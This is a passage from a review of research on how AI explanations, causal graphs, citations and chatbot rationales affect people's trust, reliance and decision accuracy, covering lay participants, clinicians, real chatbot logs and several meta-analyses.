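| Managing diabetes, people with type 2 diabetes | 61.5% | 50.0% |
| Reducing risk in retirement savings | 70.3% | 58.0% |

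The weight and diabetes-management results are for diagrams, while the retirement result combines diagrams and text. Text also lowered accuracy on the weight question, though slightly less than the diagram did.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that causal information helps people new to a subject but can hurt those with experience, perhaps because it conflicts with what they already believe. Confidence followed the same pattern. On the weight question, the diagram reduced the share of people who were very confident from 82.6% to 69.5%. On the diabetes question, it raised that share from 41.7% to 68.8% among people without experience of the disease.

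There is little direct evidence about experience. Only 23 people in the diabetes experiment had type 2 diabetes, and the fall in their accuracy wasn't significant. On a later diabetes question the fall was significant, from 100% to 41.7%, but only 19 people with the disease answered it. On the retirement question, people did worse with causal information whether or not they had managed retirement savings.

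Differences between the questions may explain part of the pattern. The weight diagram showed several real causes but not which option would work best. With the diagram, more people chose the weekend walk (14.5%, versus 9.1% without it) and avoiding friends (4.4%, versus 0.9%). For managing diabetes, the right answer was to order a salad and go for a bike ride. This combined two helpful changes, so a simple diagram could easily point people toward it.

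In the last experiment, participants answered a different diabetes question, about how to prevent the disease. Causal information didn't help people without diabetes on that question (68.9% without the information and 66.1% with it). Lack of experience is therefore not enough to make causal information useful, because people also have to be able to apply it to the choice they face.

Most people can understand simple causal information. In the same experiment, participants answered about 80% of questions correctly when the information was about invented systems, such as switches that control a conveyor belt. They had more trouble combining true information with what they already knew about food or money.

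### Graphs, explanations and stories

A causal graph uses arrows to show which things affect which others. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) studied what kind of text helps people read one. They gave 240 people graphs about private tutoring and interest rates. Half also read a direct explanation of the relationships, and the rest read a story with characters and events. Both texts contained the same causal facts and were about the same length.

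Participants then answered six multiple-choice questions about the relationships in the graphs. One type was about how to measure a total effect. In the tutoring example, lessons affect test scores partly by changing how much students sleep, so comparing only students who sleep the same amount leaves out part of the effect of tutoring.

Readers of the stories answered 91.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 87.9% for readers of the direct explanations. The main statistical analysis found no clear difference, but a secondary one favored stories (p = .042). The advantage was clearest on questions about total effects, where the secondary analysis estimated a gain of about 9 percentage points. More than three-quarters of participants got all six questions right, which left little room for higher scores with either text.

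All participants saw the graphs, so the experiment can't show whether graphs improve understanding. The researchers also marked answers against those graphs, so a participant could get full marks by understanding the graph, even if tutoring or interest rates work differently in reality.

In a separate study, Deng and colleagues watched 24 people use graphs, direct explanations and stories together. All of them used the graph or its interactive features to work out the basic structure, but they often couldn't tell from the arrows whether an effect was positive or negative. Twenty used the direct explanation to check such details. Many found stories useful for understanding an unfamiliar process, although seven said the characters or plot added distracting information. Fourteen compared different sources or looked for outside evidence, which could help users catch a wrong causal claim. One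 of them did so because the system contradicted their own experience.

### Predicting a game-playing agent

*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) used causal graphs to explain an AI agent that plays a strategy game. Players collect resources, build barracks, produce different types of fighters and attack the opponent. The graphs show how the number of units of one type affects the numbers of others. For example, having more barracks leads to more fighters.

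Eight people with long experience of such games looked at a position and predicted what would happen a few steps later. They were right in all eight cases with a causal graph and in four of eight with SHAP values. The researchers describe this only as exploratory evidence, because the study was too small for a statistical comparison. Only people with SHAP values could look back at earlier positions, so the conditions differed in more than the type of explanation.

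The experts generally rated the graphs as clear and trustworthy, but one was confused by a pair of arrows showing that more heavy fighters led to fewer ranged fighters, and that more ranged fighters led to fewer heavy ones. The expert thought this was a contradiction until a researcher explained that it was a trade-off, because the agent had to choose which type to produce.

Zhang and colleagues built these graphs from records of the agent's games, and state that the graphs describe its behavior, not its internal calculations. The method assumes that the recorded features include everything that matters. If an unrecorded feature affected the numbers of both barracks and fighters, the graph could show one affecting the other when it doesn't. The experts only predicted what would happen next, so their answers don't show whether the graph misled them about what would happen if the agent played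 differently.

### Why false causal beliefs are rarely tested

Of the six sets of experiments described here, only Tešić and Hahn's asked people separately what they would predict and what they would do to change the outcome, so only theirs could detect people mistaking a good predictor for a cause. But it measured recommendations to an imaginary friend about a single topic, and nobody had to act on them.

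Testing for this mistake is difficult because researchers have to know the real causes. Tešić and Hahn could rely on common sense about office plants and penthouses. With less obvious factors, such as how long someone has stayed in a job, researchers might not know which answer is right.

An invented world, such as Zheng and colleagues' conveyor belt, avoids this problem because its designers decide what causes what. But people have no prior beliefs about an invented conveyor belt, and the experiments on property experts and alcohol limits suggest that prior beliefs strongly affect what people learn from an explanation.

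## Studies of clinicians and of everyday use

Doctors know much more about their cases than online workers know about apartments, and their mistakes can injure patients. Either difference might help doctors use explanations better. In the experiments so far, more experienced clinicians were less likely to follow wrong advice, but even very experienced ones often did. There is little evidence that explanations helped clinicians catch an AI's mistakes.

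### Biased advice about hospital patients

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. They reviewed case descriptions of patients whose lungs had suddenly begun to fail, with symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease) was a cause.

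Each clinician diagnosed two patients without AI, then six with AI predictions. Three of the predictions came from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one. Researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see only the predictions and 226 to also see a commonly used type of image explanation.

| | Change from 73.0% accuracy without AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AI | Up 2.9 points | 0.5 to 5.2 |
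| Standard AI with explanations | Up 4.4 points | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased AI | Down 11.3 points | 7.2 to 15.5 |
| Biased AI with explanations | Down 9.1 points | 4.9 to 13.2 |

When the AI was biased, clinicians who saw explanations were 2.3 points more accurate than those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95% interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better). The experiment doesn't rule out that explanations gave some protection, but even a 7.2-point improvement would have left about a third of the harm from the biased AI.

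When Afroogh and colleagues discuss the dangers of explanations, they cite the 9.1-point fall in accuracy. This is misleading, because accuracy fell further when clinicians saw the biased predictions without explanations.

### Marks on a brain scan

A doctor can't tell from a red patch over the lungs which disease an AI has detected. A mark on a suspected brain bleed is easier to check, because she can look for blood at that spot.

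Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, asked 125 people from ten countries to look for bleeding on 50 head scans. Everyone read every scan in three separate sessions: without AI, with the AI's verdict, and with the verdict plus annotations on the scan. *The Lancet Digital Health* published the experiment in 2026. Yesil (2026) reports in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* that 50 of the participants were radiologists, that the rest were other doctors and trainees, and that the AI was right on 80% of the scans.

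The annotations made people less likely to reject correct advice and improved diagnosis and confidence, particularly on difficult scans that showed bleeding. When the annotated advice was correct, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times the odds without AI. Someone who would get 80% of scans right alone would get about 88% right with this advice. The 1.84 figure measures the combined effect of the advice and the annotations, and it excludes scans on which the AI was wrong.

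Gaube and colleagues conclude that rejecting correct advice did more damage than accepting incorrect advice. But participants saw four times as much correct advice as incorrect advice, so a less accurate AI could reverse this result.

Other experiments with images found smaller benefits. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a 2023 experiment also led by Gaube, found that annotations improved accuracy for 117 internal and emergency medicine physicians (p = .042) but made no clear difference for 106 radiologists (p = .12). The radiologists were already accurate on most cases, so they had little room to improve. The analysis covered only six cases per person, and participants knew that no real patient depended on their answers.

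The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% without AI to 87.7% when they saw an AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a saliency map. The second increase was not statistically significant. A saliency map may be less helpful than a mark on the abnormality itself.

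Explanations of individual images can also make doctors too quick to agree with an AI. RSNA's *AI Influences Diagnostic Decisions* reports a 2024 experiment with chest X-rays that compared local explanations, which concern the particular image, with global ones, which concern how the system works in general. When the AI was right, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When it was wrong, they were right 23.6% and 26.1% of the time, respectively. Paul Yi, one of the researchers, said radiologists and other doctors tended to trust the AI faster with local explanations, whether or not its advice was accurate.

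### Language models as colleagues

Radiologists have also tried using language models, mostly to list possible diagnoses. *Enhancing Brain MRI Diagnosis* reports that six radiology residents diagnosed 61.4% of brain MRI cases correctly with a language model's help, compared with 46.5% using ordinary search tools, while their confidence hardly changed. *Human-AI collaboration in large language model-assisted brain MRI differential diagnosis*, an earlier experiment with GPT-4, found that radiologists' performance improved only slightly but their confidence rose significantly, although they reported invented content in 7.4% of the model's responses.

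In *The Expertise Paradox*, four neuroradiologists and eight residents described what they saw on 40 brain scans and named their three most likely diagnoses. They then read suggestions that GPT-4.1 had based on their own descriptions, and could revise their lists. *LLM Support in Brain MRI Shows an Expertise Paradox* reports that the less experienced readers improved more but still did worse than the neuroradiologists. The model's suggestions were most accurate for the neuroradiologists, who needed the least help.

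Unlike the experiment on brain bleeds, these brain MRI experiments had no group that saw the AI's diagnosis without an explanation, so they can't isolate the explanation's effect.

AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes an experiment in which ten readers assessed chest images from 100 cases with help from a more accurate or a less accurate language model. ChatGPT-5, the more accurate one, received radiologists' written descriptions of the images. Good rationales made readers more likely to accept the model's advice, whether it was right or wrong. More expert readers accepted less of the wrong advice. With only ten readers, the experiment included few kinds of doctor.

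Citations seem to work in a similar way. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but their use of the advice depended heavily on whether it came with a supporting citation.

| | Advice without a citation | Advice with a citation |
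|---|---|---|
| Physician was wrong and adopted right advice | 34% | 77% |
| Physician was right and resisted wrong advice | 92% | 35% |

Many of these physicians apparently took the presence of a citation as a reason to believe an answer, rather than as a way to check it. The questions answered with citations may also have differed in difficulty or subject from those answered without them. Even so, the fall from 92% to 35% is much larger than most effects of explanations on online workers.

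Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) found in *Fool Me Once?* that clinicians reading medical images relied too much on the AI when it gave only written explanations. Adding visual explanations partly corrected this, perhaps because clinicians could compare them with the text.

### How much expertise protects

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025) compared how 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions with an AI's help. *Nature Medicine* published the experiments in August 2026. Written explanations misled the lay people more. The physicians resisted wrong advice better and performed best when they saw the AI's prediction without any explanation, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*.

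People in both groups deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation before forming an opinion. Xu said in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* that written explanations shown first produced "particularly strong deference" among physicians. Answering first also reduced overreliance in the experiments with meals, so its benefit doesn't seem limited to people who know little about the subject.

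Specialists might be harder to mislead in their own field than primary care physicians are with skin conditions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
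|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the inexperienced ones to be right, but they still misread more than half of those mammograms. The experiment tested advice in general, not explanations. The wrong suggestions also came right after a run of entirely correct ones, when anyone might reasonably have come to trust the product.

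### What clinicians ask for

Explanations look more favorable in research on clinicians' trust than in research on their decisions. For *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust*, Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) screened 778 articles and found ten studies that measured how explanations affected practicing clinicians' trust. Five reported more trust, three found no significant effect, and two found that the effect depended on the explanation.

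This count weights every study equally, although one study that found no effect had only two physicians and one with a positive result didn't clearly report how many clinicians took part. Another positive result came from 295 physicians in Taiwan, who were more inclined to trust and use an AI if they found its results understandable. Like the ratings of news apps, this result doesn't show which attitude caused the other. Rosenbacke and colleagues judged the risk of bias to be at least moderate in all ten studies, and their search ended in March 2023, before most research on explanations from chatbots.

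The two studies with mixed results came from one team, which interviewed doctors and pharmacists in cancer care. Some clinicians skipped the explanations because they slowed the work down or repeated what the clinicians already knew. Others misunderstood them, or read them only to confirm their first judgment. An accurate explanation can't correct a wrong diagnosis if the doctor reads it this way.

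In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (2025), Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues asked psychologists at a Danish online clinic what would make them trust a system for screening patients. The system uses patients' questionnaires to estimate whether treatment for depression, panic disorder, social phobia or a specific phobia would suit them. The psychologists tried it on artificial patient records and talked through their reactions.

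They liked seeing which answers counted for and against each prediction, because this resembled their own reasoning. They also valued a plot of the model's uncertainty, in which a wider shape meant greater uncertainty. The system also combined related answers into totals resembling the scores that clinicians already use, which made its explanations easier to interpret.

Some of the psychologists' requirements were unrelated to explaining predictions. They wanted a safeguard that flagged suicide risk and continuing evidence of how well the model performed, and they would not trust it with more complex cases unless it used patients' free-text answers. They trusted it only for low-risk work, such as screening before an interview. Interviewing psychologists is a good way to learn what they require of a system, but it can't show whether they would make better decisions with one that met those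 requirements.

### Trust in routine work

Radiologists who use an AI every day can be much harder to persuade than the experiments suggest. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists about a tool that looks for brain bleeds. While 50.8% said they trusted the tool when it agreed with them, only 3.1% said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression, which is when it could correct a mistake.

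These radiologists may have learned to be careful from frequent false alarms, since only 18.5% found the number of false alarms acceptable. Participants in an experiment haven't had that experience with the AI. The radiologists may also follow the tool more often than they realize, which a survey can't detect.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) uses hospital records to examine how radiologists responded to an AI that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The AI was introduced between 2019 and 2022. Radiologists agreed with 97% of its negative results and 84% of its positive ones. In the first year they rejected 30% of the clots it reported, so they apparently rejected a smaller share later.

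The radiologists may have learned to trust the AI, or the software or the mix of patients may have changed. High agreement on negative scans may only mean that most of them were easy to read. These records also include no comparison of scans with and without explanations, so controlled experiments are the main evidence on the effect of explanations.

### Validate the system or explain the decision?

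The Danish psychologists' request for performance data relates to a long dispute in medicine. In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* that current explanation methods can't justify an AI's decision about an individual patient. A heatmap on a chest X-ray may show which area influenced the decision, but not what in that area influenced it. The doctor has to infer this and will tend to assume that the AI used the same sign she would have used.

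The explanation can also be wrong, and the doctor usually can't tell whether it is right for a particular patient. Ghassemi and colleagues therefore put more weight on thorough validation, which means testing the system on new patients, including patients at other hospitals. They accept that explanations can help developers and auditors study a system's overall behavior.

Doctors already use some drugs without fully understanding how they work. Afroogh and colleagues, who include Ghassemi, give the example of acetaminophen, which doctors have used for decades because clinical testing showed that it is effective. *To explain or not to explain?*, a 2022 paper that considers both sides, warns that clinicians may read causes into explanations that rest on correlations.

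Supporters of explanations reply that a doctor, unlike a test result, is accountable for decisions. Combi, Amico and colleagues (2022), in *A manifesto on explainability for artificial intelligence in medicine*, call explainability a strong requirement in clinical work, needed for acceptance, accountability and legal compliance. They also want users to be able to learn how to correct an error. They concede that some clinicians can accept a partly opaque system if they understand what it does in practice.

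The stronger part of this reply is that explanations can help people find errors. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted which intensive care patients would die. A closer look showed that a visit from a priest was a strong predictor of death. The pattern is real, like the link between asthma and survival in the pneumonia records, but predictions based on it would go wrong if a hospital changed its arrangements for religious visits.

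Validation can miss such a problem if the test hospital has the same habits. It can also miss frequent mistakes in small groups. Suppose a model is right for 54% of a group that makes up a tenth of patients, and for 94% of everyone else. Its overall accuracy is 90%, which may seem good enough to a hospital that doesn't test the group separately. An explanation might suggest which group to test. The comparison with acetaminophen is weaker here too, because a tablet has the same ingredients in every hospital, while a model's accuracy can change with the patients and the way staff keep records.

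But someone who studies a model across thousands of patients can find the priest problem without showing any explanation to the doctor at the bedside. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* recommends this type of analysis, such as comparing the features that contributed most to correct predictions with those that contributed most to incorrect ones, but warns that the two sets may overlap. Ghassemi and colleagues do not object to such uses, so the disagreement is about using explanations for individual decisions.

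The evidence on that point favors validation. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians could use explanations to detect a biased model, but the explanations gave no clear protection against it. Responsibility doesn't change this much, because a doctor who has to defend a diagnosis needs medical reasons for it. A visible bleed is a medical reason, even if an AI pointed it out, but a colored patch over a lung is not.

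### When people question a chatbot

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied everyday use by analyzing 489,283 real chatbot answers and the messages that users sent next. The conversations came from one collection of chats that people had shared publicly and another of chats that users had agreed to contribute.

A language model sorted the users' replies. In 368,644 cases, the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation. Users accepted the answer in 71.3% of these cases, meaning they carried on without visibly questioning it. In the other 28.7%, they either checked it, for example by asking for a source, or challenged it by saying it was wrong or offering a correction.

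Chatbots often mentioned evidence without providing it. Biswas and Lin's software detected appeals to research, experts or other authorities in 31.9% of the answers, but web addresses in only 1.33%. A small manual check suggested that about a third of these appeals were false matches. After allowing for that, appeals were still about 16 times as common as web addresses.

Several features of an answer made questioning more likely. For each feature, the table compares answers that had it with answers that didn't, after adjusting for topic, length and other differences. A value of 1.10 means the ratio of checks to acceptances was 10% higher for answers with the feature.

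| Feature of the answer | Checking, relative to accepting | Challenging, relative to accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed uncertainty | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Suggested checking or confirming | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Declined part of the request | 1.83 | 2.09 |
| Contained a web address | 1.73 | 1.86 |

The estimates for web addresses use a less detailed adjustment because few answers contained one. Appeals to authority and disclaimers were also associated with more checking and more challenging. Across all conversations, expressed uncertainty was the only feature that clearly favored checking over challenging, and the difference was small. The difference was larger in technical conversations, perhaps because a user fixing a computer can ask a follow-up question and try the result.

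Visible reasoning, the feature closest to a written rationale, was not consistently related to the type of question. It was associated with more challenging relative to checking in the publicly shared chats, but with the reverse in the contributed chats. The two collections came from different users and different mixes of chatbots, and either difference could explain the reversal.

These features don't necessarily cause people to ask questions. A chatbot may express uncertainty because a question is difficult, and the user may have doubts for the same reason. The wording of an answer also predicted poorly what the user would do next. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, predictions from the answer's features scored 0.551, while predictions from the topic, the type of request and the position in the conversation scored 0.592.

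How often users questioned the chatbot's answers varied widely between conversations. Among conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users in the most skeptical tenth questioned more than 70% of the answers, so an average is a poor guide to how any particular person uses a chatbot.

The records don't show whether the answers were right, so they can't show whether users questioned wrong answers more often. They also leave out answers that got no reply, so they miss users who left the conversation to check a claim elsewhere.

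Private beliefs are missing for a similar reason. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he can take two medicines together, reads that he can, and then asks about alcohol. Biswas and Lin's method would count this as acceptance, even though he may doubt the answer and plan to ask a pharmacist. If he had objected, he might still have taken both medicines, and the transcript would not show that either.

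## What the studies show when pooled

Many of the experiments described so far were too small to detect a modest effect. A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate, giving more weight to the more precise studies. Researchers have done meta-analyses of trust, the accuracy of people's decisions, and how well people and AI systems perform together.

### How pooling works

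Studies use different units, so researchers first convert each result into an effect size. When a study compares two groups, the effect size is usually the difference between their average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary within a group.

Two experiments by Alufaisan and colleagues show how this works. They are among those that Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, pooled. In one, people guessed whether strangers had high incomes. The 50 who saw an AI's predictions were right 70% of the time, and the 50 who also saw rules explaining the predictions were right 73% of the time. The standard deviation was 10.56 points, so the effect size is

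$$\frac{73.0 - 70.0}{10.56} = 0.28$$

In the other task, people predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years. Accuracy was lower with the same kind of rule, at 60.0% compared with 63.9%, an effect size of −0.55. The average of the two effect sizes is slightly negative, which doesn't reflect the result of either task.

Researchers call variation between study results heterogeneity when it is larger than chance would produce. A common measure, I², estimates the share of the variation that isn't due to chance, but not how far apart the results are. A prediction interval shows that spread by giving the range in which the true effect in a new study would probably fall.

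Differences between the studies matter here because "explanation" covers very different things, from a path through a maze, which can prove an answer, to a heatmap over a lung, which can't. An average over both depends on how many studies of each kind researchers happened to run.

### A weak link with trust

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) pooled 90 studies from 2017 to 2024 and found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust, with a 95% interval from 0.174 to 0.218. This is weak on the paper's own scale, which starts "moderate" at 0.3, although Atf and Lewis call it moderate in the abstract. At that size, explainability would account for about 4% of the variation in trust.

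The narrow interval is for the average correlation, and individual studies differed much more (I² = 78%). Based on the variance that Atf and Lewis report, the true correlation in a new study would probably fall between about 0.01 and 0.37, so explainability and trust may be almost unrelated in some settings.

The studies also measured trust in different ways. Sixty used surveys or questionnaires, and 30 used qualitative methods such as interviews and observation. Atf and Lewis don't explain how they obtained correlations from the qualitative studies. They also give the main result twice, with different test statistics and slightly different estimates (0.196 and 0.194).

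The correlation's meaning depends on each study's design. If researchers randomly assigned explanations, it reflects an effect of explanations on trust. If users rated both explainability and trust, it may only reflect how much they liked the system, as with the ratings of news apps. Pooling studies makes the estimate more precise but can't remove a bias they share. Atf and Lewis conclude that explainability "does indeed bolster trust", but they don't separate the two kinds of study.

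### A small gain in accuracy

The pooled evidence on decisions comes from experiments with control groups, so it supports stronger conclusions about cause and effect. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies from 27 articles, and all the studies scored people's decisions as right or wrong. About 4,589 people took part in comparisons of explained AI advice with no advice, and 7,706 in comparisons of explained with unexplained advice.

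Two earlier analyses addressed the same questions with fewer studies. One was by Schemmer and colleagues, and the other was *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024), a first version of Haag's work.

| Analysis | Articles | Explained advice compared with no advice | Explained compared with unexplained advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | 9 | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) |
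| Haag, first version | 14 | 0.48 (0.21 to 0.75) | 0.09 (−0.01 to 0.18) |
| Haag, later version | 27 | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, AI advice with an explanation raises their accuracy by about five points compared with no advice, and the explanation accounts for less than one of those points.

Schemmer and colleagues reported no added benefit from explanations and the later analysis reported a significant one (p = .02), but their estimates are nearly the same. The later analysis included more studies, which narrowed the confidence interval until it just excluded zero. The three analyses share some experiments, so they are not independent confirmations.

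The later analysis draws 68 comparisons from at most 33 studies, and several comparisons often come from one experiment with one control group. Haag split the control groups to avoid counting people twice. But comparisons from the same experiment still share a task and an AI system, so they are less independent than the model assumes. The true interval may therefore be somewhat wider and include zero.

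Some results also differ greatly from the average. Schemmer and colleagues calculated a prediction interval from −0.59 to 0.74 for the effect of adding an explanation, so a new explanation could plausibly do substantial harm or good. Their most favorable result, 1.36, came from just 15 people who saw similar past cases while choosing insulin doses. In Haag's larger collection, removing five unusual results cut I² from 50% to 15% and left the average at 0.10. Most of those experiments therefore found a similarly small gain, while a few had very different results.

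### Weaker studies, larger gains

Haag also rated each study's risk of bias, meaning the chance that flaws in its design or reporting distorted the result. Common problems were that researchers didn't describe how they had assigned people to groups, and that they excluded participants after assigning them.

| Risk of bias | Effect of adding an explanation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
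| Some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| High | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

The differences between these groups were statistically significant (p = .02). Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant (p = .06). Only four of the 33 studies had a high risk of bias, so their larger gains might come from the tasks they used rather than from their flaws. The paper gives a p-value of .02 for the middle group, which is inconsistent with a confidence interval that includes zero. Still, the best studies provide no clear evidence that explanations improve accuracy.

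The ratings were fairly lenient. Haag rated a study as low risk if its only problem was that it had no published analysis plan, because such plans are uncommon in this field. Without a plan, readers can't tell whether researchers tried several measures and reported the most favorable one.

### The type of explanation

The type of explanation didn't make a significant difference either (p = .49). Adding a feature attribution had an estimated effect of 0.11, similar examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02. Only the effect of feature attributions differed significantly from zero, but that doesn't show that they work better than the other types, because the interval for counterfactuals runs from −0.26 to 0.21. Counterfactuals could be almost twice as helpful as the estimate for attributions, or clearly harmful. Haag concludes that type does not systematically affect performance, which is a stronger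 claim than these intervals support.

Results vary widely even within one type of explanation. *How explainable AI affects human performance*, a review of 68 user studies of saliency maps, found that the maps can help people perform better, but quite often make no difference or even worsen performance. Benefits were less common when the task was about the image than when it was about the AI. A saliency map might therefore help a developer study a classifier but not help a doctor read a scan.

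None of Haag's three categories covers written rationales. Atf and Lewis also focused on AI that doesn't generate text, so these two analyses provide little evidence about the written explanations that chatbots now give.

### People and AI together

Studies that compare explained with unexplained advice don't show whether the person should be involved at all. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone (0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself (−0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07).

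Two tasks from Cabrera and colleagues show how both can be true:

| Accuracy | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

With hotel reviews, people and the AI together did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. With birds, they did better together than either did alone. Both results fit the overall pattern, in which the combination outperformed both by 0.46 on average when people were better than the AI, and did worse than the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust their own answer.

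Whether the AI explained its advice made no significant difference to these results. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers give explanations less attention and study other factors, such as how to divide work between people and AI. Their test is less direct than Haag's, because it partly compares experiments that differed in many other ways. The results also varied so much (I² = 97.7%) that a modest effect of explanations could easily go undetected.

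In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same studies and reached a more hopeful conclusion. They point out that participants typically had one session, no practice and no feedback on whether they had been right, and that the median number of cases was 30. Only 10 of the 74 papers included such feedback.

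When people had explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (−0.31, interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was 0.30, but the interval included zero (−0.18 to 0.48). Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can learn how reliable the AI is.

This is plausible, but as Berger and colleagues acknowledge, none of the experiments varied feedback alone. The comparison also shows what feedback might add to explanations, not what explanations add for people who already get feedback. The evidence from individual experiments is mixed. In the investment game, where nobody learned the results until the end, explanations were associated with lower accuracy. But people who read GPT-4o's arguments about students and incomes got feedback after every decision, and the arguments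 didn't improve their accuracy.

Even if feedback would solve the problem, many users won't get it in time. Berger and colleagues note that noisy or delayed feedback makes learning harder, and loan officers get feedback that is both noisy and delayed.

### What researchers measure most

A pooled estimate can cover only what the original researchers measured. Universität der Bundeswehr München's *Artikel von Prof. Peters im Journal Information Systems Frontiers* (2026) presents a review of 107 experimental papers on explanations. The reviewers searched 20 journals and conferences in information systems and human-computer interaction, followed citations, and recorded which outcomes each paper studied.

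| Outcome | Papers, of 107 |
|---|---|
| Trust in the system | 51 |
| Acceptance of the AI's advice | 37 |
| Task performance | 35 |
| Understanding of the AI | 19 |
| Engagement, including learning | 10 |
| Recognizing the AI's errors | 7 |

Seven times as many papers studied trust as studied whether people recognized errors, although helping people catch errors is one of the main reasons for giving explanations. Most studies were online experiments, and few used a working AI system. The reviewers found little research on long-term effects, and only six papers examined combining several explanations. The search left out medical journals, so the balance may differ in medical research.

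### More trust, similar decisions

Explanations can increase trust but leave accuracy almost unchanged, because the effect gets weaker at each step from attitude to decision. Suppose, for illustration, that explanations raise trust by 0.4 standard deviations. This is roughly equivalent to a correlation of 0.196 if every study compared two equally sized groups, one with explanations and one without.

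Suppose also that raising trust by one standard deviation raises reliance by 0.3 standard deviations. Reliance then rises by 0.12 standard deviations. If the standard deviation of reliance is 15 percentage points, people follow 1.8 more recommendations in every 100.

If the decisions are yes-or-no, the AI is right 70% of the time, and people can't tell which of the extra recommendations are right, following them corrects about 1.3 of every 100 decisions and makes about 0.5 wrong. Accuracy rises by about 0.7 points. With a standard deviation of 10 points, that is an effect size of 0.07, close to the pooled estimates. The effect size would differ under other assumptions.

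The average effect can also be near zero when overreliance rises sharply, as in the invented bank example. Accuracy there fell by only half a point, so with the same standard deviation of 10 points, the effect in a meta-analysis would be −0.05. To detect the rise in overreliance, researchers would have to pool results for right and wrong advice separately, and none of these analyses did.

### No pooled measure of causal understanding

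None of these meta-analyses pooled a measure of causal understanding. Atf and Lewis pooled trust, and the others pooled performance. Haag excluded experiments in which people predicted what the AI would do, to keep the remaining studies comparable, so that analysis doesn't cover understanding of the system either. The review of 107 papers mentions causability when discussing transparency and understanding of the AI, but doesn't count it as a separate outcome.

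Pooling accuracy also discards any evidence an experiment collected about people's beliefs. A pooled analysis would include the share of right decisions in the investment game, but not the finding that explanations led people to give too much weight to competitiveness. It couldn't include the experiments on Tom's salary, because nobody scored people's recommendations as right or wrong.
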